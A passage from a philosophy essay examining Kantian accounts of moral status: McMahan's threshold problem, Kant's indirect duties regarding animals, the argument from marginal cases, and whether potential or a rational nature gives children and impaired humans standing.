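McMahan starts from this problem. *The Ethics of Killing* holds that the wrongness of killing a being below the threshold depends on its interest in continuing to live, while beings above it command equal respect, whatever their interests. The threshold is then "not so much a line as a chasm", and every child has to cross it all at once. Yet no child changes overnight from a being we could sacrifice for the greater good into one who is inviolable.

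McMahan roughly estimates that children clearly lack autonomy until they are more than a year or two old and recognisably have it by six or seven. In between, it may be indeterminate whether they have it. If we treat these years like the earlier ones, killing a four-year-old is less serious than killing an adult, which hardly anyone believes. If we treat them like the later ones, four-year-olds get full protection, but the jump in status still occurs, only at a younger age, and we may have to give the same protection to gorillas with similar capacities. McMahan therefore proposes an intermediate status for beings in this range, who would be neither freely available for sacrifice nor fully inviolable. This proposal changes the status we think the child has, so it is more than a policy of caution.

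In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) refines the proposal so that protection rises with capacity throughout the range. We could sacrifice a being near the bottom to prevent a harm only slightly greater than the one we caused, while a being near the top would be almost as inviolable as a person. A child who reached the upper threshold would therefore become only a little more inviolable.

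McMahan's view ranks many young children below adults. In terms of Floris and Timmer's dilemma, he gives up the equality of small children with adults to keep adults well above dolphins. The upper threshold also raises a problem. McMahan asks whether we could ever sacrifice someone just above it for the sake of beings just below it. If we could not, however many of them there were, a tiny difference in capacity would again have an enormous effect. If we could, persons would have less protection than the upper threshold was supposed to give them, and this would apply to Ben as much as to Ann, since all persons have the same status.

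Ebert concludes that intermediate status doesn't solve the problem. It does at least make the problem smaller. But McMahan concedes a more general criticism from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, who says that natural capacities, which come in degrees, and Kantian intuitions, which need sharp boundaries, form "an essentially unstable combination."

### Does the capacity for morality arrive all at once?

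A Kantian can reject the first step of the objection by holding that the capacity to act on moral law is either present or absent. Someone who reasons badly about morality or often gives in to temptation still has this capacity but uses it poorly.

Christiano makes a similar claim, that crossing the threshold produces a new kind of being. Christiano thinks that giving a chimpanzee human powers of reason would replace it with a different being rather than improve it, whereas improving an ordinary person's reasoning leaves us with the same person. This is hard to apply to children. A three-year-old who grows into a thoughtful seven-year-old is still the same child. So either crossing the threshold doesn't produce a new being, or the child was already a being of the rational kind before it could reason. The second answer appeals to the child's nature or potential rather than to a capacity it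 has now. Christiano admits that the metaphysics behind the idea may prove intractable.

The capacity itself also seems unlikely to appear suddenly. A child might at two give back a toy because an adult insists, at three complain that it's unfair when others get more, and at five sometimes give up a toy because it's another child's turn, even with nobody watching. The five-year-old seems to be acting on a moral principle, but perhaps only with friends, or only when not too tired. Learning to read is similar. A fluent reader can do something that a non-reader can't do at all, yet there is rarely a particular day on which a child could first read. Even if moral requirements are all or nothing, so that a promise either binds you or doesn't, the ability to understand them may not be. Thorpe's more generous reading of "humanity" would move the change to an earlier age without making it any more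 sudden.

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan develops another possible defence from Warren Quinn's work. Killing people normally overrides their will, and we either override someone's will or we don't. Anyone autonomous enough to understand that death would end their plans might therefore count as fully autonomous in this matter. But deciding who is autonomous enough still requires a threshold. McMahan also points out that tweaking someone's nose against their will overrides it just as completely, but is obviously not as bad as killing them.

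Finally, a Kantian could fall back on Kant's view that moral freedom is not a psychological capacity, so we cannot learn when it begins by watching a child gradually develop. McMahan thinks our worth should depend on properties we can show we have. If we discovered that determinism was true and that we lacked this kind of freedom, we would hardly conclude that people no longer deserved respect.

So the Kantian reply succeeds only in part. An adult who acts on principle may well differ in kind from a newborn, just as day differs from night although dusk comes between them. But this difference can't justify a sudden jump in status at some point in childhood. A Kantian must either accept that status increases as the child develops, which fits badly with the view that dignity has no degrees, or find a reason for respecting the child that applies before the child can act on principle.

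## What did Kant think we owe to animals?

Kant explained why we should treat some beings well even though they can't act on principle, but he worked this out for animals rather than for small children. He argued that we have duties regarding animals but owe them to human beings. This account doesn't give animals a lower grade of dignity, and Kant used it to reconcile two attitudes toward them. In an essay on the beginnings of human history, which Korsgaard quotes, he imagines the first time a human told a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for human use. From then on, he writes, humans regarded animals as "means and instruments to be used at will". Yet he also thought it wrong to overwork a horse, and he praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting a worm back on its tree after studying it.

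### Kant's rules

Kant published his views on this in section 17 of the Doctrine of Virtue, the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:442–443). According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), it is the only text on the ethics of animals that he authorised himself. The other main source is the *Lectures on Ethics* (27:459–460), which comes from students' notes. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, advises against relying on its exact wording, although the surviving sets of notes agree closely on this topic. Between them, the two texts contain these rules:

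- We may kill animals, but only quickly and without pain.
- We may make them work, but not beyond their strength, and only as hard as we would have to work ourselves.
- We may not perform agonising experiments on them "for the sake of mere speculation" when we could reach the same end without such experiments.
- We may not be cruel to them for sport.
- We should be grateful to an old horse or dog, as if it were a member of the household, and a master should keep a dog that has grown too old to work until it dies.

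Kant's rule about experiments is ambiguous. Korsgaard reads him as forbidding painful experiments that are merely speculative, and also any that have an alternative. But he may have meant to forbid only experiments that are both speculative and avoidable, which would allow a painful experiment done out of curiosity if nothing else could satisfy the curiosity. The remark about sport comes from a discussion of vivisection, where Kant says that experimenters act cruelly but can justify it by their praiseworthy aim, whereas "any such cruelty for sport cannot be justified". He doesn't mention hunting there, though Korsgaard reasonably applies the remark to killing for sport as well.

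These rules were progressive for the eighteenth century, and Camenzind notes that the one about gratitude goes beyond any current welfare law. But they omit the weighing of harm to animals against expected benefit, which most European regulations on animal experiments now include. Suppose researchers could find a slightly better cream for a mild rash only by causing 200 dogs severe pain. Kant asks whether the purpose is good and whether there is a gentler way to achieve it. Unlike a utilitarian, he doesn't ask whether the cream is worth the pain, because he gives the dogs' interests no weight.

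### Why we can't owe a duty to a dog

Kant holds that a person's duty to any subject is "moral constraint by that subject's will". If I promise to drive you to the station, you gain some control over what I do, since you can hold me to the promise or release me from it. Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, give the example of a borrowed book. I have a duty not to damage the book, but I owe that duty to the lender, who could presumably release me from it by letting me write in the margins. A dog can want its dinner and bark for it, but on Kant's view it has no will that could impose a moral requirement on me or waive one, because it takes no part in the lawmaking by which persons bind each other.

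He adds that we can have duties only to persons we can meet in experience. As far as we can tell by reason alone, then, we have no duties to God or angels either, whom Kant discusses in the same few pages as minerals, plants and animals. So when he says that we owe a being nothing, he doesn't always mean that it has little worth. He believes both things about animals, but he would need a separate argument for each.

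According to Kant, people who feel that they owe something to an old dog are mistaking a duty to themselves that concerns the dog for a duty to the dog. He calls this confusion an "amphiboly". In the *Lectures on Ethics* he considers a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. The man "does not fail in his duty to the dog, for the dog cannot judge", but he acts inhumanly and damages in himself the humanity that he ought to show to other people.

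### To whom we owe the duty, and why

*Précis of Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2022) separates Kant's view into two parts. First, we owe it to ourselves, not to the animals, to treat them kindly. Second, we owe this to ourselves because cruelty, indifference and ingratitude towards animals encourage the same vices towards people and so make us less capable of virtue. Someone could accept either part without the other. They might think that cruelty degrades the person who commits it, whatever it leads to, or that cruelty to animals does lead to violence against people but we owe kindness to the animals themselves.

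Kant's two texts give rather different versions of the second part. The *Lectures* emphasise the effect on other people: "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, cruelty violates a duty to oneself, because it dulls our sympathy with animals' pain and so weakens a natural disposition that is useful to morality in our relations with others. Kant similarly argues that wantonly destroying beautiful things, such as crystals and plants, weakens our ability to love something apart from its use, though he thinks cruelty to animals is much more opposed to our duty to ourselves.

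He also classes the duty not to be cruel as a perfect duty, one that leaves no latitude about how far to fulfil it. A man who tortures cats would therefore violate it even if he never hurt a human being. Camenzind concludes that the usual complaint about Kant's doubtful psychology applies only to the *Lectures*. This seems too generous to Kant, because the published argument still requires that cruelty dulls sympathy. It drops only the further claim that people with dulled sympathy go on to hurt others.

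### Why should cruelty spill over?

Kant uses William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751) as an illustration. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument* summarises their story. Tom Nero torments animals, grows up to be a murderer and is hanged, and anatomists then dissect his body. Kant also says that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries, because the sight of death has hardened them.

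Hogarth's story is fiction, but Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, thinks Kant is probably right that people who mistreat animals are more likely to mistreat other people. This doesn't establish that mistreating animals causes people to mistreat each other. Some people may be callous towards everyone, in which case stopping them from hurting animals wouldn't make anybody else safer.

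Even if cruelty to animals does lead to cruelty to people, it isn't obvious why. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from a 1974 book, Nozick supposes that doing anything at all to an animal is perfectly all right in itself. Someone who believed this, and kept the difference between animals and people clearly in mind, should have no trouble refraining from harming people. People who enjoy hitting a baseball aren't more likely to hit someone's head. Nozick also doubts that butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. He admits that whether cruelty spreads in this way is an empirical question, but finds it puzzling that an innocent activity should make anyone worse.

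The natural reply is that a cow is much more like a person than a baseball is. A cow struggles and bellows when you hit it, and to keep hitting it you have to ignore signs of pain that you also rely on when you deal with people. The same reply answers an argument from Broadie and Pybus. They argue that if using animals as means led us to use people as means, so would using anything as a means, and we ought never to use a hammer. But Kant objects to cruelty, not to use, so he needs only a psychological difference between animals and hammers, which obviously exists.

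Kant's example of the doctors is more awkward for him. Surgeons in his day operated on patients who were awake and screaming, so they had to learn to ignore signs of pain. If this hardened them, it was a good reason to keep them off juries, but nobody concluded that surgery was wrong. If hurting an animal were as innocent in itself as surgery, we should treat its effect on character as a risk to guard against, too. But Kant condemns cruelty to animals, and the hardening it causes doesn't seem enough to justify that.

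*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a dissertation, suggests that Kant would have been more consistent if he had told people to stop drawing the analogy between animals and humans, rather than act on it. He thinks we sympathise with animals because they resemble us, but also that they lack the one feature that makes a being matter morally. If a child felt guilty about scolding a doll, we would explain that the doll doesn't mind. Kant could answer that a dog, unlike a doll, feels pain, and that people can't lose their sympathy for dogs and keep it for humans. This is plausible, but it bases the duty to be kind to dogs on how poorly our feelings distinguish dogs from people.

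Broadie and Pybus object to any such reliance on psychology. They argue that whether cruelty dulls sympathy is a fact about human beings, whereas Kant's theory is supposed to derive duties from rationality as such. They may be asking too much, since what we have to do often depends on ordinary facts. In Timmermann's example, if I can repay a debt to you only by cheque, I have an indirect duty to write one. But there is nothing morally good about writing cheques, and if I also have the cash, I may pay with that. If kindness to animals is like writing the cheque, we could just as well keep our sympathy alive in some other way, such as by reading sad novels.

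Timmermann also reports a nastier possibility raised by Allen Wood. If torturing puppies released our aggression and made us kinder to people, Kant's argument would seem to make torturing them a duty. Human psychology probably doesn't work like this, but most of us don't think the case against torturing puppies depends on whether it does.

### Is the view incoherent?

Korsgaard argues that the second part of Kant's view is incoherent. If animals resemble us in the ways that make it possible to be cruel to them, the objections to cruelty to people also apply to cruelty to animals.

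We can be cruel to a dog but not to a stone, because a dog can suffer and nothing is bad for a stone. Suffering is also a large part of what is wrong with cruelty to a person. So perhaps the dog's suffering itself counts against hurting it, which would give us an objection to cruelty that doesn't mention our character. If its suffering doesn't count, hurting the dog is morally more like smashing a stone, and it's unclear why doing so should corrupt us. Ingratitude raises the same problem. We can't be ungrateful to a bicycle, however long we have ridden it. Kant says that a faithful dog's service "deserves reward", though only by analogy with human service. If the dog really deserves a reward, it seems we owe it one, and if it doesn't, we aren't ungrateful when we withhold it.

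Calling Kant's view incoherent is probably too strong, because he can avoid the contradiction. He thinks cruelty to a person is wrong because it fails to respect a rational being, not simply because it hurts. A dog's pain can therefore arouse the same sympathy as a person's without raising the same moral objection.

But the reply has two problems. If someone burns a stranger with a cigarette for fun, the pain surely matters in its own right, and not only because causing it shows disrespect for the stranger's reason. It is also odd that anyone who believes the theory must keep up their sympathy with the dog's pain while believing that the pain itself gives them no moral reason to care about it.

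### Caring about the dog itself

Kant's position looks better if we read him as asking us to care about animals themselves, not just to practise kindness on them. Kain (2010), in *Duties regarding animals*, holds that Kant's duties regarding animals involve "direct concern for animals because of their nature". Kain draws on Kant's biology, psychology and anthropology, and thinks Kant understood animals better than his critics assume. On this reading, love and gratitude are fitting responses to a dog because it feels pain and may have spent years helping its household. I owe it to myself to be someone who cares about such a creature, and I can't be that person if I keep a dog merely to practise kindness.

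Some of Kant's other remarks support this. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) quotes the lecture notes (27:710), where Kant says that to torment animals, or "otherwise treat them without love, is demeaning to ourselves". Here the cruel act itself seems demeaning, whatever it leads to. Camenzind cites a passage in which Kant says that animals can awaken love in us but never respect. So Kant's view allows love as a fitting attitude toward animals, even though persons require respect.

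Timmermann's example of a babysitter helps explain how someone could owe a duty to one being and care about another. The babysitter has agreed to look after the child and owes it to the parents to do so, but has to think about what the child needs, and a good babysitter does this out of care for the child. Timmermann admits that the analogy is imperfect, partly because the child can grow up to be a person.

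Kain's reading suggests a good answer to Nozick. Someone who enjoys hurting a cow is already callous, so we needn't predict how they will treat people. On this reading, Wood's example of the puppies is no longer a problem either, because torturing them would be a failure of love even if it made us kinder to people.

It's less certain that Kant held this view. In section 17 he says that sympathy with animals is useful to morality in our relations with other people, which sounds instrumental. Timmermann concludes that, for Kant, nothing about an animal makes it morally good to treat it decently, so he rejects Lara Denis and Onora O'Neill's view that duties regarding animals are genuine duties. Camenzind likewise thinks that animals' interests count for nothing in themselves in Kant's theory. This reading seems closer to Kant's published text than Kain's, but Kain's makes for a better theory.

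Even the better theory is hard to limit in the way Kant wanted. If compassion is a fitting response to a dog's pain, then the pain gives me a reason for compassion, and presumably also a reason not to cause it. A Kantian could accept this and still say that I owe the duty to myself, because only a being with a will can hold me to it. This would keep the first part of Kant's view and give up the second. Wood instead drops the assumption that we must owe every duty to somebody.

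On Kant's view, the dog would still have no complaint of its own. Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, objects that Kant fails to capture the common thought that when we wrong an animal, we violate a duty to that animal. For Kant, someone who lets a horse starve violates a duty to himself. If he later felt guilty, he could apologise only to himself, or perhaps to humanity, and it seems strange that he could not owe the apology to the horse.

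### What an indirect duty protects

Nozick asks whether it would be all right to snap your fingers to some music if you knew that this would kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owned. If the only objection is the effect on your character, it may be a weak one. You wouldn't see or hear the cows, so you would have little sympathy to suppress, perhaps less than if you kicked one dog. The effect on you might also be much the same for ten cows as for ten thousand. An indirect duty of this kind protects animals according to how hurting them affects us, which needn't depend on how badly we hurt them or how many we hurt. It protects the horses and dogs we live with better than a pig on a distant farm, whose meat a shopper can buy without ever hearing the animal squeal.

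The duty may also lapse for someone who knows they are the last person on earth because, as Nozick points out, spillover would be impossible. According to the *Lectures*, we should be kind to animals for the sake of humanity, so this person would apparently be free to torture them. *The Metaphysics of Morals* is less clear, because the last person still has duties to themselves and might have to preserve their capacity for sympathy as part of their moral character. But Kant values that capacity for its use in relations with other people, which the last person will not have. On Kain's reading, the duty remains because cruelty would still be a loveless way to treat a creature that calls for love.

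Suppose that the last person sets fire to a cat an hour before dying. Their character has hardly any time to get worse, and no other people are left to suffer if it does. Most people would still think the act wrong, and the obvious reason is that it harms the cat.

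## What does the argument from marginal cases prove against Kant?

Kant's theory seems to give a newborn baby no more than it gives a dog. We have duties about how to treat it, but we don't owe them to it. People who can accept this about the dog usually can't accept it about the baby. The argument from marginal cases turns this reaction into an objection, and a version of it goes back to Porphyry in the third century. Directed at Kant, it runs roughly as follows:

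1. If Kant is right that only rational nature has absolute worth, we owe nothing to a being without it.
2. Newborn babies and some people with profound cognitive impairments don't have it.
3. So if Kant is right, we owe nothing to these humans.
4. But we do owe them something.
5. So Kant is wrong, and something besides rational nature matters in its own right.
6. Whatever this other thing is, some animals have it too.
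7. So we owe something to some animals as well.

Kant could not easily have rejected step 4. As Wood points out in *Kantian Ethics* (2008), Kant calls children persons and gives them nearly the same status as adults. Yet Kant doesn't think small children can set ends according to reason, and he never explains why they should count as persons.

The case against Kant is complete at step 5, before the argument mentions animals. Someone could accept it and reject step 6, on the ground that these humans have something no animal has. As Bauer and Svolba explain in *Justice at the Margins*, this requires a morally relevant characteristic that all human beings have and no animals have. Reason and language don't qualify, because some humans lack them, and neither does the capacity to feel pain, because many animals have it. Membership of the human species is shared by all humans and no animals, but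 we would need to know why it matters morally.

### Raising animals or lowering humans

Suppose a man has roughly the mental abilities of a dog, and a laboratory could test a useful drug on either of them. Most people believe that the laboratory may use the dog, that it may not use the man, and that mental abilities decide such questions. These beliefs can't all be true, but the argument alone doesn't show which one to give up. Someone who is surest that we must protect the man may decide to protect the dog too, while someone who is surest that we may use the dog could conclude that we may use the man.

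Singer has used the argument both to defend animals and to question whether all human lives have equal value. In his early work he asked whether experimenters would do the same thing, for the same purpose, to a human with severe and irreversible brain damage whose mental level was no higher than the animal's. If they would not, he argued, they are biased towards their own species. He expected that without this bias researchers would do only a tiny fraction of their animal experiments. *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) proposes dropping the belief that all human lives have equal value and adopting a graduated view for humans and animals alike. BioEdge (2026), a bioethics news site, quotes him applying this view to killing. He allows that it may be worse to kill a normal human who wants to go on living than to kill an animal. But he thinks it would be speciesist to say this of every human,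 because some people with profound impairments have less of the relevant capacity than some animals.

The American philosopher Tom Regan used the argument to raise the moral status of animals. In *Animal Nations*, he argues that if humans have a natural right to life, animals do too, so slaughtering them painlessly is still wrong. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, he says that all normal mammals over a year old have the same basic moral rights.

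Neither Regan's conclusion nor Singer's suits Kant. Regan's would give rights to beings that Kant regards as things, and Singer's would give up the equality of human beings. Kantians could save the theory by denying that we owe anything to the man in the laboratory, but few want to.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *marginal cases on trial* discusses Singer's point that we would think it crazy to treat people with an IQ of 70 to 85 worse than those with an IQ of 85 to 100. A defender of reason might reply with a threshold view, on which differences in intelligence matter only below some minimum. According to the post, marginal cases also rule out this reply, because some humans fall below any plausible minimum and most of us still think it wrong to harm them for a small benefit.

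Many people object to the argument's name because it seems to place disabled people at the edge of humanity, and because infancy isn't marginal if everyone goes through it. Bauer and Svolba report that the philosopher Oscar Horta prefers "species overlap" for another reason. He objects that the word "marginal" makes us think only of capacities, while people also defend the special status of humans by appealing to relationships, such as family bonds, which some humans lack too.

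### Respecting the parts of reason

Some Kantians hold that a newborn has rational nature. Korsgaard warns against confusing stages of life with kinds of being, and Fix, in *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, distinguishes possessing practical reason from having developed it. *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* instead denies that animals are nonrational. Some apes may be rational, but that wouldn't bring newborns under Kant's protection unless they were rational too.

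Wood and Onora O'Neill reject step 1. The Formula of Humanity tells us to treat humanity as an end "in your own person or in the person of any other". Wood takes these words to express what he calls the personification principle, that we can respect rational nature only by respecting it in some person, so every duty is a duty to a person. In companion papers from 1998, he and O'Neill propose dropping this principle. Garthoff, in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, gives the resulting shorter formula: we should use humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, wherever we find it. O'Neill had already argued in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism* (1997) that reasoning from obligations gives us fairly strong, if incomplete, reasons to protect individual animals.

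Wood still holds that reason is the only basic value, but he thinks respecting it includes respecting fragments of it, and the conditions it depends on, in beings that don't have the whole. A dog has desires and preferences, feels pain and may care for its puppies. Wood calls such capacities the "infrastructure" of rational nature. He argues that when we frustrate a dog's desires just to amuse ourselves, we act much as we do when we show contempt for a person, and so we disrespect reason even though the dog can't reason. Wood even claims that Kant's principles imply the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham's advice to ask whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason.

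In *Kantian Ethics*, Wood goes further and says we should treat small children as persons in an extended sense. A person in the strict sense is a being that can reason and answer for its actions. On his view, small children have the same dignity and the same right not to be killed, although adults may make decisions for them. He argues that nobody who respected reason would neglect it in a child who has begun to develop it, or in an adult who has lost it for a time through injury. He doesn't think any nonrational animal should count as a person even in the extended sense. But he thinks we should be more concerned about animals that care for others than about those that merely feel pleasure and pain, because caring is a larger part of reason.

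Kahn raises three objections to the 1998 proposal. The first is that dropping the phrase about persons doesn't extend the principle to any new beings, because every being with rational nature is already a person. If all the lions in a country live in zoos, a rule that protects lions in zoos already protects every lion, and deleting "in zoos" doesn't extend it to other animals with claws. Respect for fragments of reason is a further principle and needs its own argument. Kahn admits that this is mainly a complaint about how Wood presents the idea, since Wood could defend the further principle directly.

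Kahn also objects that the principle covers too much. Human beings can't reason without oxygen, so if we must respect whatever reason depends on, we should apparently respect oxygen. Wood replies that he never meant us to value every precondition of reason. We have to interpret what our conduct expresses about reason, and breathing expresses no contempt for it. This answers the objection, and Kahn accepts that some reply of this kind would work. But it makes the principle less helpful for explaining why it is wrong to hurt a being that can't reason. It's hard to see how we would judge that hurting such a being expresses contempt for reason unless we already thought it wrong.

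Garthoff has a more damaging version of this worry. If we value the American interstate highways because they make travel efficient, we have reason to value their bridges, but not a bridge that no interstate reaches. Similarly, if desire and feeling matter because they are parts of reason, it's unclear why they should matter in a dog, where they aren't. Wood can answer that hurting a dog resembles hurting a person, but then the dog's protection would depend on its resemblance to a person, as it did for Kant.

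The third objection is that Wood and O'Neill address the problem of value but not that of moral responsibility. Wood partly answers this in his book, where he says that we don't hold persons in the extended sense responsible in the way we do adults. Kahn wants children to have a "training wheels" version of responsibility.

Wood's theory has more trouble with someone who will never reason. He treats a child as a person because the child's reason has begun to develop and we ought to further it. This doesn't apply to a man whose brain has never allowed him to reason and never will. The man has fragments of reason, such as desire and affection, but so does a dog, and Wood doesn't count the dog as a person in the extended sense. Wood can't appeal to the man's species either, because he agrees with Singer that species membership can never by itself be a reason for giving someone the status of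 a person. So the argument from marginal cases works against the revised theory too, because if fragments are enough to make the man a person in the extended sense, they should be enough for the dog.

### Concern and respect

Garthoff accepts step 5 and gives up the claim that reason is the only basic value. The argument starts from the belief, which nearly everyone holds, that each of us has reasons to promote our own well-being. According to Garthoff, the best explanation for these reasons is that we are conscious. The fact that things can be good or bad for us isn't enough to explain them, because warm currents are good for a hurricane and nobody thinks we should look after hurricanes. But if consciousness makes my well-being matter, it makes the well-being of every conscious being matter, and I would be making an exception of myself if I ignored theirs. Garthoff concludes that all conscious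 beings merit concern, which rules out indifference to how their lives go.

Rational beings also merit respect, which rules out coercing, deceiving or destroying them. Garthoff says they merit it because their choices can make things valuable. A Scrabble enthusiast has good reason to learn words that contain a Q but no U, while knowing them would be nearly worthless to someone who had never taken up the game. A being that can give its aims this kind of value deserves treatment that takes this ability into account. A dog can't do this, so we owe it concern but not respect.

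Garthoff's account gives a baby a claim of its own, and for a better reason than Wood's, because the reason includes what hurting the baby does to the baby. Garthoff admits to having no conclusive proof that conscious beings are entitled to concern, a stronger claim than that we have reasons to show it. The larger difficulty is that, on this account, a newborn merits concern but not respect, just like a dog. Garthoff holds that rational beings have a higher standing than nonrational ones and uses this to explain why we should save people before animals in an emergency. By the same reasoning, we should apparently save an adult before a newborn, and nothing in the two principles puts the newborn ahead of the dog. The account therefore gives these humans moral standing, but a lower moral status than most people think they have.

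Cholbi revises Kant's view in a similar way, but only for animals. Kant assumed that anything good must either be good unconditionally, like a good will, or depend on a good will for its goodness. Cholbi thinks that an animal's welfare is good in neither way, and that asking which applies is like asking whether Paris lies north or south of a sea on the moon. On this view, we have a direct duty to promote animal welfare, but we may weigh consequences in a way that Kantians reject for persons. This would be harder to accept for babies, since it might allow us to hurt one baby to spare two others the same pain. Garthoff avoids the problem by holding that each individual merits concern, so producing the largest total of well-being is not enough.

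### Leaving the line where it is

Kahn leaves Kant's line in place and gives moral reasons for treating the humans outside it well. This in effect weakens step 4, because we can have duties regarding these humans that we don't owe to them. The table lists Kahn's six arguments, which groups each applies to, and whom we would owe the resulting duty to.

| Argument | Small children | People with advanced dementia | People who never could reason | To whom we would owe the duty |
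|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral education | Yes | No | No | Mostly other people |
| Doubt about who is a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | The being itself, if it is a person after all |
| Potential | Yes | No | No | Perhaps the child |
| Habit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ourselves and other people |
| The earlier person's interests | No | Yes | No | The person as they were before |
| Moral progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Society |

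According to the argument from moral education, children learn to be persons only through practice, much as an opera singer needs training as well as mature vocal cords, so we have to treat them as persons, and as responsible to some extent, before they are. Parents may have a special duty to do this, and everyone has a duty not to make the world worse. This is sensible advice about bringing up children, but Kahn concedes that following it means play-acting. It also gives us no reason to be gentle with a baby with a fatal illness who won't live long enough to learn anything.

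According to the argument from doubt, children are like a basket of identical white beads, exactly one of which is a natural pearl. You would keep all the beads safe to avoid losing the pearl. Likewise, we should treat all children as persons, because we can't tell when a child becomes one, wronging a person would be terrible, and the precaution is a small burden. If a four-year-old is already a person, this protects someone with a claim of her own. But our uncertainty doesn't give a claim to a child who isn't yet a person, just as it doesn't make the other beads valuable. The comparison also works badly for newborns, since hardly anyone suspects that a day-old baby can already assess its reasons. A Kantian might say that even a minute chance of personhood is enough, because a person's worth can't be weighed against anything else. But then we should apparently treat mice as persons too, unless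 we are certain that they aren't.

Kahn relies most on children's potential, which doesn't cover those who will never reason. The argument from habit applies Kant's argument about animals to children, and Kahn adds that people greatly overestimate their ability to confine cruel habits to one part of their lives. The argument is more plausible for children than for dogs because children are more like adults. But Kahn acknowledges that it gives a child no claim, because the duty rests on our own value and that of other persons.

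People with advanced dementia can't relearn how to reason, so the arguments from education and potential don't cover them. The argument from doubt sometimes does, and so does the argument from habit, because these people still smile when they eat something they like and reach for help when they fall. Kahn adds an argument that covers people who used to be persons. Someone's interests can go unmet without their knowing it. If a husband wants a faithful wife and she is secretly having affairs, his interest is unmet, however happy he feels. Likewise, we can still satisfy or betray the interests someone had before their mind failed.

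In Kahn's example, you promise your ailing but lucid grandmother that you will take care of her, and you do until she no longer recognises you. Then you stop visiting because you can't be bothered, and she dies of hunger and thirst. Kahn thinks you have wronged the woman you made the promise to. Wronging her doesn't require changing the past. If a man shaves this morning, it becomes true of Kant that one more man has shaved since his death, though nothing has happened to Kant. Even without a promise, most people have an interest in not being abused if they become demented.

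Unlike the arguments from habit and education, this argument does give a claim to someone who is clearly a person. But the claim belongs to the grandmother as she was before her mind went. If she had sincerely said then that nobody need bother about her afterwards, the claim would presumably lapse. The argument takes no account of her thirst, which would be just as bad.

For people who never could reason, only the arguments from doubt, habit and moral progress are left. The argument from doubt doesn't help when the impairment is unmistakable. Kahn denies that we may use these people for target practice, but doesn't share the intuition that they deserve the respect we owe fully rational beings. Kahn also thinks our duties regarding them are less strict than those regarding children. Rawls's conviction that we have a duty towards them seems to require more than this.

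The argument from moral progress adapts a remark often attributed to Gandhi, that we can judge a nation by how it treats its animals. If we ought to promote our society's moral progress, we ought to treat profoundly impaired people with care. But caring for them counts as moral progress only if neglecting them is already wrong, and the argument doesn't explain why it is. Kahn notes that it also applies to other nonrational beings, so it can't explain why the laboratory should spare the man and use the dog. To explain that, a Kantian would have to point to something about the man other than his present capacities.

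## Does the potential for reason, or membership of a rational species, give a being standing?

A newborn baby can't reason, and some adults never could. A Kantian who thinks we owe more to them than to animals with similar abilities has to appeal to something other than what they can do now. Kantians usually appeal to the fact that human beings are rational by nature. That could mean that a human will become rational if all goes well, that every human already has reason in an undeveloped form, or that humans belong to a kind of being that normally reasons. People often treat these as one claim, but they need different arguments and cover different people.

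| Why the being counts | Healthy newborn | Newborn with a fatal illness | Adult who has lost reason for good | Adult who never could reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will become rational | Yes | No | No | No |
| It already has reason in an undeveloped form | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| It belongs to a rational kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Becoming rational later

The standard objection to the argument from potential is that a being doesn't have a status just because it will have it later. A six-year-old who will one day be president can't yet command the army. By the same reasoning, a baby who will become a person doesn't yet have a person's claims.

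One could reply that an army is no use to a six-year-old, whereas a baby can benefit from protection now. But so can a puppy, so this reply no longer depends on the baby's potential.

In his defence of abortion and infanticide, Michael Tooley imagined a chemical that would make a kitten's brain develop into one like ours. Hardly anyone thinks we would have to inject every kitten. Tooley argues that withholding the injection is morally no different from stopping its effects before the kitten starts to think like a person. So we wouldn't have to spare an injected kitten either, although it would have much the same potential as a human baby. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to help can reject this equivalence, but they would then have to say that the injection alone, before it had changed anything in the kitten's mind, made killing it as bad as killing a baby.

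Potential does matter indirectly. If someone injures a baby and leaves her in pain for life, the adult she becomes will have a complaint that any Kantian can recognise. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) makes this point about fetuses and draws a conclusion that looks paradoxical. Injuring a fetus can frustrate the strong interests of the later adult, while killing it frustrates only the interests it has at the time. He thinks those interests are weak, because the strength of our interest in a future depends on how closely we are psychologically connected to it, as well as how good it would be. A fetus has almost no such connection to its adult self, and a newborn has little more. So potential explains fairly well why we mustn't do babies lasting harm, but not why we mustn't kill them.

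Potential gives no standing to an adult whose brain can't support reason. We could count what medicine might one day do for him as potential, but a technique that gave him reason could presumably give it to a chimpanzee too. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, finds it difficult to explain why we should improve such a person's brain unless it is equally important to improve the brains of comparable animals.

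### A predisposition in every human being

Kant doesn't rely on what a child will become. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:280–281) he writes that a couple's offspring is a person, whom they have brought into the world without its consent. He infers that they may not destroy the child as if they had manufactured it, and that they must try to make it content with its condition. Patrick Kain thinks that, contrary to Wood's complaint, Kant had a principled reason for counting small children as persons, which we can find by putting together his biology, his psychology and his account of where freedom comes from. In outline it goes like this:

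1. Living things inherit predispositions from the original stock of their species. Circumstances can develop a predisposition or stunt it, but they can't add one or take it away.
2. Reason isn't a stronger form of the abilities that other animals have. However sharp an animal's senses and memory became, they would never turn into reason.
3. We can't conceive of a physical process that produces a free being, because earlier causes determine everything such a process produces.
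4. So a child doesn't acquire reason and freedom while growing up. It has them from the start as a predisposition, and growing up only allows it to use them.
5. All human beings come from the same stock, so all of them have this predisposition, including those who will never use it.

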